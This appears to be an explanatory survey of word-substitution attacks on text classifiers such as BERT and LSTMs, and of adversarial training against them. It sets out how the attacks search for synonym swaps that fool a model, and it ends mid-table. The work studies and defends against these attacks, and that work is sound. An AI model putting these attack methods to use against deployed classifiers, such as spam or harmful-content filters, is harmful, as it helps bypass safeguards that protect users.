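# Adversarial training of text classifiers against synonym and word-substitution attacks

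## What is a word-substitution attack, and what does training against one mean?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters, fake-news detectors and programs that label reviews positive or negative. A word-substitution attack replaces some words of a text with synonyms or near-synonyms until the classifier gives a wrong answer, although a human reader would still put the text in its original category. Adversarial training is a defence in which developers include such altered texts in the training data, each with its correct label, in the hope that later attacks will fail.

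Researchers ran most of the experiments on this subject between 2018 and 2022, on models that are very small by 2026 standards. The usual targets were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time; convolutional networks (CNNs), which scan short runs of words; and BERT, a 2018 language model whose common version has 110 million parameters. BERT learns to fill in hidden words in a large body of text, and researchers then fine-tune it for a particular task.

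Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews from the IMDB dataset with 90% accuracy. One short review complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors, and the model labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changed the first two uses of "terrible" to "horrific", the third to "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". With these five of the review's forty words changed, the model labelled it positive with 59.8% confidence, even though "horrific" is if anything harsher than "terrible".

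### Embeddings and synonym sets

A neural classifier first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers (300 in the IMDB model above) that represents the word as a point in space. Methods such as GloVe compute these numbers from the contexts in which words occur in very large collections of text, so words with similar contexts end up close together. An attacker looking for synonyms can't rely on a word's nearest neighbours alone, because opposites also occur in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows that the GloVe neighbours of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and that the nearest neighbour of "east" is "west". Swapping those words would change the text's meaning, so a changed prediction would not be an error.

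To fix this, they adjusted finished vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties. They measured distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so vectors at right angles have distance 1. The first penalty applies to any pair of antonyms closer than 1. The second grows with the distance between known synonyms. The third applies when words that started out as neighbours move apart, which preserves most of the original arrangement. With 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, the procedure takes under two minutes on a laptop. The neighbours of "expensive" in these counter-fitted vectors are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". These are much better, though "afford" is not a synonym, and the neighbours of "British" still include "London" and "BBC".

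A synonym set is the list of replacements that an attack allows for a given word, and attacks differ considerably in where they get it. The 2018 genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues takes the eight nearest neighbours within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in a space of counter-fitted word vectors. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), uses the same kind of vectors but allows up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Both attacks use these vectors only to choose replacements, and the classifier under attack has its own word vectors.

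Other attacks take substitutes from lexical databases. PWWS, introduced in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng et al., 2019), uses synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. It also replaces names of people, places and organisations with other names of the same type that do not occur in texts of the correct class. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi et al., 2019) uses HowNet, a database that tags words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. On IMDB, Zang and colleagues counted an average of 13.92 substitutes per word from HowNet, compared with 3.55 from WordNet and 3.44 from counter-fitted vectors filtered by a language model. For "pie", WordNet has no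 synonym, while HowNet yields more than fifty words, including "cheese" and "popcorn".

The last source of replacement words is a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts the words that fit a gap. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to propose replacements. These suit the sentence but can change its meaning. For "good" in "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad". *BAE* therefore filters the candidates by part of speech and by a separate model's estimate of sentence similarity. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible while BERT predicts, which makes the candidates closer to it in meaning. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. For sentiment tasks, *BERT-ATTACK* also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms.

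### How many variants one text has

If every word can change independently, the number of variants of a text is the product of the sizes of its synonym sets, where each set includes the original word. A 20-word text with eight substitutes per word has 9²⁰ variants, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. Classifying them all at a thousand texts a second would take about 385 million years. Real reviews are longer, and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ variants per IMDB review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹, under rules close to those of the genetic attack.

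Limiting the number of changed words shrinks the space drastically. With at most four changes, the 20-word text has

1 + 20·8 + 190·8² + 1,140·8³ + 4,845·8⁴ = 20,441,121

variants, where the first factor in each product counts the ways to choose the positions. The same computer would finish in under six hours. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, proved the general point: for any fixed limit r, the time to check every variant grows only polynomially with text length, roughly as length to the power r. Finding the smallest successful change with no fixed limit is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Even polynomial growth hurts, however. A 200-word review with the same four-word limit has about 2.7 × 10¹¹ variants, which is more than eight years of work at a thousand texts a second.

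Successful variants are also rare, so random guessing seldom finds them. Yang and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on IMDB and succeeded in over 89.7% of cases by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet when they drew substitutions at random, the model kept the correct label with probability above 0.9 in more than 90% of the regions they sampled. An attack therefore needs to use the model's scores to guide its search. All the attacks described here are black-box, meaning the attacker submits texts and reads the confidence scores without access to the model's parameters.

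### Greedy attacks

A greedy attack ranks the words of a text by their importance to the prediction and then replaces them one at a time. TextFooler, the standard example, deletes each word in turn and records how far the correct label's score falls. If the deletion alone flips the prediction, it also counts the rise in the wrong label's score. It then works down the ranking from the top, skipping function words such as "the". At each word it tries every substitute that has the same part of speech and leaves the sentence similar enough to the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. If any substitute flips the prediction, the attack chooses the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it chooses the substitute that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves on to the next word.

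Jin and colleagues used this simple recipe to cut BERT's accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing 6.1% of the words. An LSTM's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 0.3%. Against BERT, the attack needed an average of 1,134 queries (runs of the target model) per review, and the reviews averaged 215 words.

PWWS orders the words differently. For each word, it finds the synonym that most lowers the correct label's probability, then multiplies that drop by a weight based on the word's saliency, which is the drop caused by replacing the word with an unknown-word marker. It therefore starts with words that the model depends on and that have a damaging synonym. Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with simpler methods using the same WordNet synonym sets. Against a bidirectional LSTM with 84.86% accuracy on IMDB, random replacement left 37.79% accuracy after changing 17.77% of the words.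 Going through the text from left to right and choosing the best synonym at each step left 3.57%, and PWWS left 2.00% while changing only 3.38% of the words. On long reviews, most of the gain came from picking the right synonym, and the ordering added a little more.

BAE and BERT-Attack keep the greedy search but get their substitutes from a language model. BERT-Attack ranks words by masking them rather than deleting them, and it calls its language model only once per text, so nearly all of its computation goes to querying the target model. Li and colleagues reported that it reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 11.4% with an average of 454 queries, fewer than half of TextFooler's. BAE can also insert new words, which makes it stronger than substitution alone. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BERT's accuracy on IMDB fell to 46.0% when BAE could only replace words and to 22.0% when it could either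 replace or insert them.

A greedy search visits each position once and never goes back, so it can miss a pair of changes that have a large effect only in combination. Population searches address this weakness.

### Population searches

The genetic attack keeps many altered versions of a text at once and breeds better ones from them. Its building block is a routine called Perturb, which makes one change:

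1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many neighbours in counter-fitted space and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. It takes the eight nearest neighbours within distance 0.5, and a language model keeps the four that best fit the surrounding words.
3. It runs the classifier on each of the four and keeps the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

The attack first applies Perturb 60 times to the original text to create a population of 60 variants. It scores each variant by the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label, and stops if the classifier already gives the best variant that label. Otherwise, the best variant passes unchanged into the next generation, and 59 new variants fill the remaining places. For each new variant, the algorithm draws two parents at random, favoring those with higher scores. In the crossover step, the new variant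 takes each word from one parent or the other with equal chance. In the mutation step, Perturb changes one more word. The cycle runs for at most 20 generations, and a result that alters more than 20% of the words counts as a failure.

Alzantot and colleagues tried this attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews that their LSTM had classified correctly. It succeeded on 97% of them and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying Perturb greedily, without a population, succeeded on 52% and changed 19% of the words, so breeding made a large difference.

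These figures depend on the attack's exact rules. The original attack determines the permitted neighbours and language-model scores from the text as already altered, so one change can allow or rule out another, as Jia and colleagues pointed out. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used a faster version in *TextAttack*, a software library that rebuilt 16 published attacks in a common framework. Its language check is stricter and always refers back to the original text. On 100 IMDB reviews and a different LSTM, this version succeeded 73.0% of the time and changed 4.0% of the words.

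The other well-known population search is the particle swarm optimisation (PSO) attack of Zang and colleagues, which takes its substitutes from HowNet. It keeps 60 variants of the text, called particles, which each start as the original with one word changed. The algorithm records the best variant that each particle has reached and the best that the whole swarm has reached. In each round, a particle may move towards its own best variant and then towards the swarm's best by copying words from them. Over the 20 rounds, the probability of moving towards its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the probability of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the search spreads out early and converges late. Random mutations add new words, and they become less likely as the variant departs further from the original. The attack succeeded on 100% of IMDB texts against a bidirectional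 LSTM and on 98.7% against BERT.

Part of that success comes from the longer lists of substitutes. To isolate the search itself, Zang and colleagues also ran each algorithm with the same WordNet substitutes. Against BERT, the share of correctly classified texts on which each search succeeded was:

| Search | IMDB (film reviews) | SST-2 (single review sentences) | SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) |
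|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| PSO | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |

The gap between the genetic and greedy searches is widest on the long reviews, where there are many combinations to explore. It narrows on the short SNLI sentences, and against the LSTM on SNLI the greedy search beat the genetic one, 57.7% to 51.4%.

A population search needs many queries to the model. In the comparison that Li and colleagues published with BERT-Attack, the genetic attack used 6,493 queries per IMDB review, against 1,134 for TextFooler. That many queries is tolerable for testing a finished model on a thousand texts, but it is a serious obstacle for a defender who wants fresh attacks on tens of thousands of training texts.

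### Training as a min-max problem

The usual formal statement of adversarial training comes from image recognition, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss L, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each input. For word substitution, write B(x) for the set of all variants of a text x that the synonym sets allow. The objective is then

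min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over x′ in B(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches B(x) for the variant on which the model does worst. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to improve the model's performance on that variant. If the inner maximum were exact and small enough for a given text, no substitution in B(x) could change the prediction on that text. The objective covers only B(x), so an attacker with a different synonym list could still use a word missing from the one used in training.

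The inner problem turned out to be manageable for images. A pixel can change by any small amount, so the attacker can follow the gradient of the loss, the direction in which it rises fastest. Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This suggested that one good run comes close to the worst case such methods can find. An attacker can't follow the gradient this way with words, because a small step from the vector for "terrible" usually doesn't land on another word.

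Defences for text differ mainly in how they handle this inner maximum. The most direct approach runs an attack such as PWWS or TextFooler and trains on the results, which approximates the maximum with whatever variant the search finds. Alzantot and colleagues tried a simple form of this in 2018 and gained no robustness. Other defences let the embeddings move continuously, either by any small amount or only within the region that a word's synonyms span, so that gradients become usable again. Jia and colleagues minimised a provable upper bound on the maximum instead.

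### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that a model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attacker has tried to change each one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked texts on which the prediction changes. Attackers normally skip texts that the model already gets wrong, and in that case accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defences, reports that an undefended BERT had 92.1% clean accuracy on IMDB and that TextFooler succeeded on 88.8% of its attempts, which leaves 10.3% accuracy under attack. Some papers report accuracy under attack only over texts that the model classified correctly at first, which makes their figures higher than they would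 be over the whole test set.

Two further measures of the attacker's effort are the share of words changed and the number of queries. The query budget is the most queries an attack may make for one text. Li and colleagues set it at 50 times the number of words, because a greedy search with 50 substitutes per word needs about that many. They also capped the share of changed words at 10% on IMDB and at 30% on the much shorter texts of AG News, a news-topic dataset. They left out the genetic and PSO attacks, which were slow and performed poorly within the budget.

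Defenders most want to know a model's robust accuracy, the share of test texts for which every variant in B(x) gets the correct label. Accuracy under a particular attack can only overstate it. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that text, but a failed one may have missed a variant that would have succeeded. The overstatement can be large. In the WordNet results above, 27% of the IMDB texts that BERT had classified correctly survived the greedy search, but only 3.8% survived PSO with the same substitutes, so most of the texts that survived the greedy search were in fact vulnerable.

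No single attack reliably gives the lowest accuracy. On AG News, Li and colleagues measured 19.1% accuracy for their undefended BERT under TextFooler and 27.2% under BERT-Attack, but on IMDB they measured 10.3% under TextFooler and 5.8% under BERT-Attack. The two attacks draw on different substitutes, so the comparison does not separate the strength of each search from the size of its substitute set. Running several attacks and counting a text as safe only if every attack fails on it lowers the estimate towards the true value, but cannot show that the estimate has reached it.

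Random sampling does not solve the problem, because it can miss rare variants that change the prediction. By the bound that Yang and colleagues use, 738 random variants are enough to estimate the share of all variants that a model classifies correctly to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however many variants there are. But a text with one misclassified variant in a million would almost certainly pass such a test, and a good search could still find that variant. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof for each text that no variant in B(x) changes the prediction, and the share of texts with such a proof is the certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues reported certified accuracy as a lower bound on their models' robust accuracy and accuracy under a genetic attack as an upper bound.

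## Does it matter whether attack examples are made once or throughout training?

The simplest way to train against attacks is to attack a finished classifier, add the successful examples to the training data and train again. In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues tried this by using their genetic attack against an LSTM to produce 1,000 altered reviews from the IMDB training set. They added these to the 25,000 originals and trained a new LSTM from scratch. The new model classified nearly 100% of the added examples correctly, but it was no more robust than the old one on test reviews.

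The failure is partly due to the training examples covering too few variants. The added examples came to 4% of the original training set, and each showed the model only one of the enormous number of possible variants of a text. A network can memorise that few examples without changing how it handles other inputs.

Attack examples also become outdated as the model changes. Suppose the old model misclassified a review when "terrible" was replaced with "horrific", because it gave "horrific" too little negative weight. Retraining corrects that weight, but an attacker searching the new model can try another neighbour of "terrible". The min-max objective uses the worst variant for the model's current parameters θ, whereas a fixed set contains variants chosen against an earlier model.

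Offline augmentation trains on a fixed set of attack examples, while online augmentation generates new ones against the current model during training. Online augmentation was hardly practical with the genetic attack, which took an average of 43.5 seconds per successful attack on IMDB. At that rate, one pass over the 25,000 training reviews would have taken about twelve and a half days on the same graphics processor.

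### Would better examples have helped?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, suspected that the quality of the examples was at fault. If attack examples read unnaturally, they argued, a classifier can learn to fit them without changing its treatment of real sentences. Their own attack, MHA, uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It favours sentences x in proportion to

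π(x) ∝ LM(x) · C(ỹ | x),

where LM(x) is the probability that a language model gives the sentence and C(ỹ | x) is the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label ỹ. At each step MHA proposes to replace, insert or delete a word, which turns x into x′. It accepts the change with probability

min{1, π(x′) g(x | x′) / (π(x) g(x′ | x))},

where g(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. The chain drifts towards sentences that are both fluent and misclassified. A white-box version, which has access to the model's parameters, only replaces words and uses gradients to shortlist the candidates.

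They then retrained an LSTM on IMDB from scratch with examples from each attack and attacked the result with all three. The attack success rates were:

| Examples added to training | Genetic attack | Black-box MHA | White-box MHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Genetic | 93.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Black-box MHA | 93.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
| White-box MHA | 92.4% | 97.5% | 100.0% |

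Training on examples from the genetic attack did not reduce MHA's success, while training on MHA examples slightly reduced the genetic attack's success. Zhang and colleagues took this as support for training on fluent examples, but the difference is small. Every attack still succeeded more than 92% of the time, so none of these fixed sets gave useful protection.

MHA also doesn't require its replacements to be synonyms. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a man holding a microphone in front of his mouth. MHA changed the second from "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his car", and the classifier correctly switched from "entailment" to "neutral". Training on that pair with its old label would teach the model a mistake. On IMDB, the attack did not change sentiment words or negations, and volunteers who checked 40 altered reviews from each attack found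 that nearly all kept their original label.

### Random variants without a search

A defender who knows the synonym sets can add randomly altered texts to the training data without running an attack. Jia and colleagues used this as a baseline in 2019. For each training text, they drew four variants uniformly from all those the synonym sets allowed and trained on them with the correct label. Under the genetic attack on IMDB, an LSTM's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 33.0% and a CNN's from 7.9% to 35.2%. A large random set therefore improved accuracy under attack when 1,000 examples found by search had not, although the attack rules in the two experiments differed somewhat.

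Jia and colleagues tried adding between 1 and 64 variants per text with the CNN, but never reached high accuracy under attack. They found that the attack could still break the model by changing many words at once, and random samples cover too few of these combinations. The same method did much better on SNLI, where the attack may alter only one short sentence. There, a simple model that adds up the word vectors of each sentence went from 40.5% to 68.5% accuracy under attack.

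### Offline and online training compared

Ivgi and Berant (2021) compared all of these options in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and SST-2, and RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on BoolQ, where the model answers yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

Their offline procedure has three steps:

1. Train a model on the original data.
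2. Attack that model once on every training text and keep the altered text with its correct label.
3. Train a new model on the original and altered texts together.

In their online procedure, half of every batch is original texts. The other half is different training texts that the attack has just altered to mislead the current model as much as possible. Both halves count equally in the loss. An epoch ends when the model has seen each text once in its original form and once altered, so a three-epoch run attacks each text three times, each time against a later version of the model.

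They ran both procedures with TextFooler, a new attack named BFF, and a crude random attack that draws 1,000 variants, runs the model on all of them and keeps the one it handles worst. They also tested random augmentation with 1, 4, 8 or 12 variants per text, which doesn't use the model to choose variants.

### How BFF searches

BFF stands for best-first search over a factorised graph. Each node in the graph is a permitted variant of a text, and an edge joins two variants that differ by a single substitution. A plain greedy search scores every neighbour of the current text, moves to the one with the lowest probability for the correct label, and repeats. This takes many queries on long texts. An average IMDB review in these experiments had 97.3 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, or about 350 neighbours, so 1,000 queries would not be enough for three full steps.

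Factorising splits each step in two: BFF first estimates how much each position matters by trying one random synonym there, then tries all the synonyms only at a promising position. This reduces the number of queries per step on the average review from about 350 to about 100. TextFooler saves queries in a similar way, but it ranks the positions only once, at the start. BFF ranks them again after every substitution, since one change can alter how much the other words matter.

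BFF's best-first search can return to an earlier branch. It keeps a list of the variants it has scored and always continues from the one with the lowest probability for the correct label. Ivgi and Berant illustrate this with a short film review that the model labels positive. After one substitution, the two best variants give the positive label probabilities of 0.60 and 0.65. A greedy search follows the first and fails, because the variants that fool the model can be reached only through the second. BFF switches to the second branch once the first branch's continuations give the positive label a probability above 0.65, and it then finds the variants that fool the model. When Ivgi and Berant removed the backtracking, the attack succeeded less often, especially on BoolQ.

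### What each method gained and what it cost

Ivgi and Berant counted a text as safe only if both BFF and TextFooler failed to fool the classifier on it with 2,000 queries. The table gives accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts each from IMDB and BoolQ and 872 from SST-2. The number in brackets is the training time as a multiple of ordinary fine-tuning time.

| Training | IMDB | SST-2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
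| Ordinary | 41.2% (1×) | 80.5% (1×) | 50.0% (1×) |
| 1 random variant per text | 50.3% (1.5×) | 83.5% (1.9×) | 52.2% (2.1×) |
| 4 random variants | 57.0% (4.5×) | 83.6% (3.8×) | 58.4% (5.1×) |
| 8 random variants | 60.9% (8.0×) | 83.3% (5.4×) | 61.3% (9.3×) |
| 12 random variants | 60.1% (11.5×) | 84.2% (6.3×) | 63.0% (13.2×) |
| TextFooler, offline | 49.0% (56.1×) | 83.5% (3.0×) | 61.5% (8.6×) |
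| BFF, offline | 54.3% (60.0×) | 84.6% (5.4×) | 62.3% (63.2×) |
| Worst of 1,000 random, online | 68.5% (249.3×) | 84.9% (14.8×) | 66.0% (280.4×) |
| TextFooler, online | 67.4% (58.0×) | 84.0% (3.9×) | 65.3% (28.1×) |
| BFF, online | 78.9% (270.7×) | 85.3% (21.1×) | 68.7% (215.9×) |

None of these methods lowered clean accuracy much. The largest drop was 0.8 points, on SST-2. On IMDB and BoolQ, every method matched or slightly beat ordinary training.

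On IMDB, training on four random variants per text beat training on either offline attack and took less than a tenth of the time. The advantage was smaller on other datasets. On BoolQ, eight random variants came within a point of offline BFF in about a seventh of the time, but offline TextFooler did equally well and took the same time as random sampling. FreeLB, which trains on small changes to the embeddings, reached 62.5% on IMDB, better than any offline method, in 1.8 times the ordinary training time.

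The methods perform almost the same on SST-2 because each text has so few permitted variants. The average text has nine words, of which 2.7 have synonyms, about 2.4 each. The rules allow changes to at most 10% of the words, rounded up, which means one word in a text this short. That leaves only six or seven altered versions, and twelve random draws will usually include most of them. By the same arithmetic, an average IMDB review has around 10³⁷ permitted variants, and the choice of examples matters a great deal there.

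Online BFF gave the highest accuracy under attack on all three datasets. It closed 72% of the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on IMDB and 54% on BoolQ. It also made training 21 to 271 times slower, so a one-hour fine-tuning run on IMDB would take eleven days. This slowdown is why developers built faster attacks, such as A2T, for use during training.

The cleanest test of timing uses the same attack to make examples once before training (offline) or throughout training (online). With TextFooler on IMDB, offline training took 56 times as long as ordinary training and online training took 58 times as long, but accuracy under attack was 49.0% offline and 67.4% online. Part of the gain might come from variety, since online training shows the model three altered versions of each text and offline training shows it one. Variety can't account for much of the gain, though, because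 going from one random variant per text to twelve added only ten points on IMDB, with no further gain after eight variants.

Most of the slowest IMDB and BoolQ runs happened only once because they took so long. Repeated runs with random variants on IMDB had standard deviations of 1.4 to 2.1 points, so the 18-point gap for TextFooler is too large to be noise, but differences of two or three points may be noise.

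### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

A model could simply have learned the habits of the attack it trained against. To check this, Ivgi and Berant ran four attacks separately on the IMDB models, including a version of the genetic attack that no model had met in training. Accuracy under each attack was:

| Training | Random attack | TextFooler | BFF | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
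| Ordinary | 73.1% | 70.2% | 49.9% | 54.1% |
| Random attack, offline | 74.8% | 74.7% | 52.9% | 59.1% |
| Random attack, online | 87.0% | 76.4% | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| TextFooler, offline | 67.7% | 77.5% | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| TextFooler, online | 81.1% | 84.2% | 69.7% | 73.7% |
| BFF, offline | 75.4% | 76.9% | 58.6% | 64.1% |
| BFF, online | 87.0% | 84.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

Offline TextFooler training gained 7.3 points against TextFooler but only 2.6 against the genetic attack, and it made the model weaker against random variants. Online training with the same attack gained nearly 20 points against the genetic attack. Online training therefore taught the models something more general than the substitutions one search method picks most often.

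Testing only with the training attack would also have been misleading. The models trained online against TextFooler and against BFF score 84.2% and 84.9% under TextFooler, but they are nine points apart under BFF.

However, training and all these attacks used the same synonym dictionary, the same limit on the share of changed words and the same filter for unsuitable synonyms. The filter was stricter than in earlier attacks, and Ivgi and Berant checked it with human readers. The models had not trained against the genetic attack's search method, but they had trained on the words it could insert. The ranking of training methods therefore applies to a defender who knows the attacker's exact word list. Random augmentation benefits most from this assumption, because it works by showing the model substitutions from that list. Ivgi and Berant left testing against other lists to future work.

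The assumption matters because the lists that attackers use have little in common. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the replacements that different sources offer for the same word overlap. Of the replacements offered by either counter-fitted vectors or WordNet, an average of 1.6% were offered by both. The overlap between counter-fitted vectors and a BERT-style language model was 3.6%.

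Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, came closer to testing across lists. Their Geometry attack uses gradients to find the most influential word, takes replacements from BERT, and discards those too far from the original word in counter-fitted embedding space. It takes 0.44 seconds per text on AG News, compared with 2.48 for TextFooler, which is fast enough to make new examples during training. They fine-tuned BERT on AG News either with one ready-made attack example per training text or with new examples for every batch.

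Training on examples made once beforehand cut the Geometry attack's success rate from 86.2% to 55.3%, while training on examples generated throughout cut it to 20.7%. For TextFooler, which neither model had trained against, the rate fell from 87.6% to 59.4% and 25.1%, respectively. For PWWS, which takes its substitute words from WordNet, it fell from 63.6% to 42.0% and 26.1%. Generating examples throughout training gave more protection against all three attacks, even when the word list changed. The advantage was smaller against PWWS, as one would expect if part of the protection is specific to the words seen in training.

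### Evidence since 2024

Formento and colleagues normally generate attack examples once, during the first epoch. When they regenerated the examples every epoch, they saw no significant improvement, but they tested this only with BERT on MR, a small film-review dataset with 8,500 training texts. Their method adds a term to the training loss that measures the distance between the model's internal representations of clean texts and attacked texts as groups, and training pulls the two groups together. A fixed sample may be enough to show where the group of attacked texts lies, even if it is too small to teach the model each weakness individually. If so, the finding would be specific to this kind of loss.

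Other recent comparisons favour fresh examples. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) reports a test on logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, using small numerical changes to the inputs instead of word swaps. At the larger of two attack strengths, attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time against a model retrained with ten ready-made attack copies in its training data, and 1.6% of the time against a model trained on examples generated during training. The problem of attack examples going stale is apparently not limited to language or to large networks.

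In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of machine-written text against an attacker that replaces important words, updating both at the same training steps. They then tested the detector on paraphrased texts. With static attack examples, the paraphrases' success rate fell to 34.5% by the fifth epoch and stayed there. When they updated the attacker too, the rate fell to 3.5% after six epochs. They also added ready-made paraphrases to the training set of an otherwise ordinary detector. This cut the success rate of paraphrasing from 70.6% to 6.3%, but TextFooler's success rate was still 70.0%, compared with 72.3% with no defence.

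That last result fits the assessment in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) that adversarial training mostly improves robustness to the attacks seen in training. The detector trained against the updating attacker did better than this suggests. TextFooler had a success rate of 6.1% against it and PWWS 5.9%, although it had trained on neither. However, its training attacker also worked by replacing words. That attacker had a success rate of 46.1% because it found weaknesses that TextFooler and PWWS missed.

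## How can the attacks used in training be made cheap enough?

Online training with BFF gave the best protection on IMDB, but it took 271 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who wants new adversarial examples throughout training needs a much faster attack. Unlike an outside attacker, the developer has access to the model's gradients. A2T and FGPM, two attacks designed for use in training, replace many of the classifier runs with gradient calculations.

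### Where the time goes

TextFooler runs the classifier once per word to rank the words before it changes any of them, which takes 215 runs for an average IMDB review. Its similarity check uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can take up to 9 GB of graphics memory, leaving little room to train a BERT-size model on the same card.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) measured how much computation the ranking step takes. It compared several search methods for attacking a BERT classifier on 1,000 Yelp reviews, with the same permitted substitutes for each. One method ranked words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding, which takes a single forward and backward pass regardless of text length. The table gives attack success rates and average queries per review when queries were unlimited.

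| Search | Counter-fitted substitutes | HowNet substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9%, 61 queries | 72.3%, 279 queries |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2%, 55 | 77.6%, 189 |
| Ranking by deletion (as in TextFooler) | 33.7%, 189 | 91.9%, 364 |
| Greedy, scoring every position at each step | 39.5%, 810 | 93.2%, 3,668 |
| Genetic | 37.6%, 5,098 | 89.3%, 11,015 |
| PSO | 47.2%, 20,279 | 96.6%, 62,346 |

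With counter-fitted substitutes, gradient ranking succeeded almost as often as deletion ranking and used less than a third as many queries. The lists of substitutes were short, so deletion ranking used most of its queries to rank words. With HowNet's longer lists, gradient ranking's success rate was 14 points lower than deletion ranking's, and it saved only about half the queries.

### How A2T works

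Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, built A2T (short for "Attacking to Training") on gradient ranking and a smaller similarity checker. The attack handles a text as follows:

1. It runs the classifier forward and backward once. The importance of word i is I(xᵢ) = ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient at that word's embedding. BERT splits some words into pieces, and A2T averages over the pieces.
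2. Starting with the most important word, it looks up the word's 20 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted space. Yoo and Qi compute these lists once in advance. A neighbour must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original word.
3. It drops any substitute with a different part of speech. It also drops any that brings the similarity of the whole text to the original below 0.9, as measured by DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that needs a tenth of the Universal Sentence Encoder's memory.
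4. Like other greedy attacks, it runs the classifier on the remaining substitutes, keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

The attack may change at most 10% of the words, and in training it may make at most 200 queries per text. In the published code, TextAttack's *A2T*, the word limit is never below four, so the attack can replace a fifth of the words in a 20-word sentence.

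Yoo and Qi timed three attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews against BERT. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, TextFooler with gradient ranking took 8,760, and A2T took 5,988, or about six seconds per review. Even A2T is slow for training, since attacking each of their 20,000 IMDB training reviews once at that speed would take 33 hours.

They therefore saved time in the training schedule too. The model trains for one epoch on the original texts alone. Before each of the next three epochs, A2T attacks the training texts in random order until it has enough successful examples to equal 20% of the training set, which is 4,000 on IMDB. The model then trains on the originals and the new examples, with the two losses weighted equally. Because the examples are generated before training resumes, the attack's extra networks don't take up memory needed for training. However, an example can be up to an epoch out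 of date when the model trains on it, whereas Ivgi and Berant's online training attacked the current model for every batch.

### What A2T gained

Yoo and Qi attacked 1,000 test texts from each of four datasets: IMDB, MR, a 30,000-review sample of Yelp, and SNLI. They allowed 2,000 queries per text for their own attacks and 5,000 for the others. A2T-MLM is a variant of A2T that takes its substitute words from BERT. The table gives the attack success rates against BERT, in percent, after ordinary training and after A2T training.

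| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6 → 61.7 | 37.7 → 33.2 | 47.1 → 42.5 | 77.9 → 76.7 |
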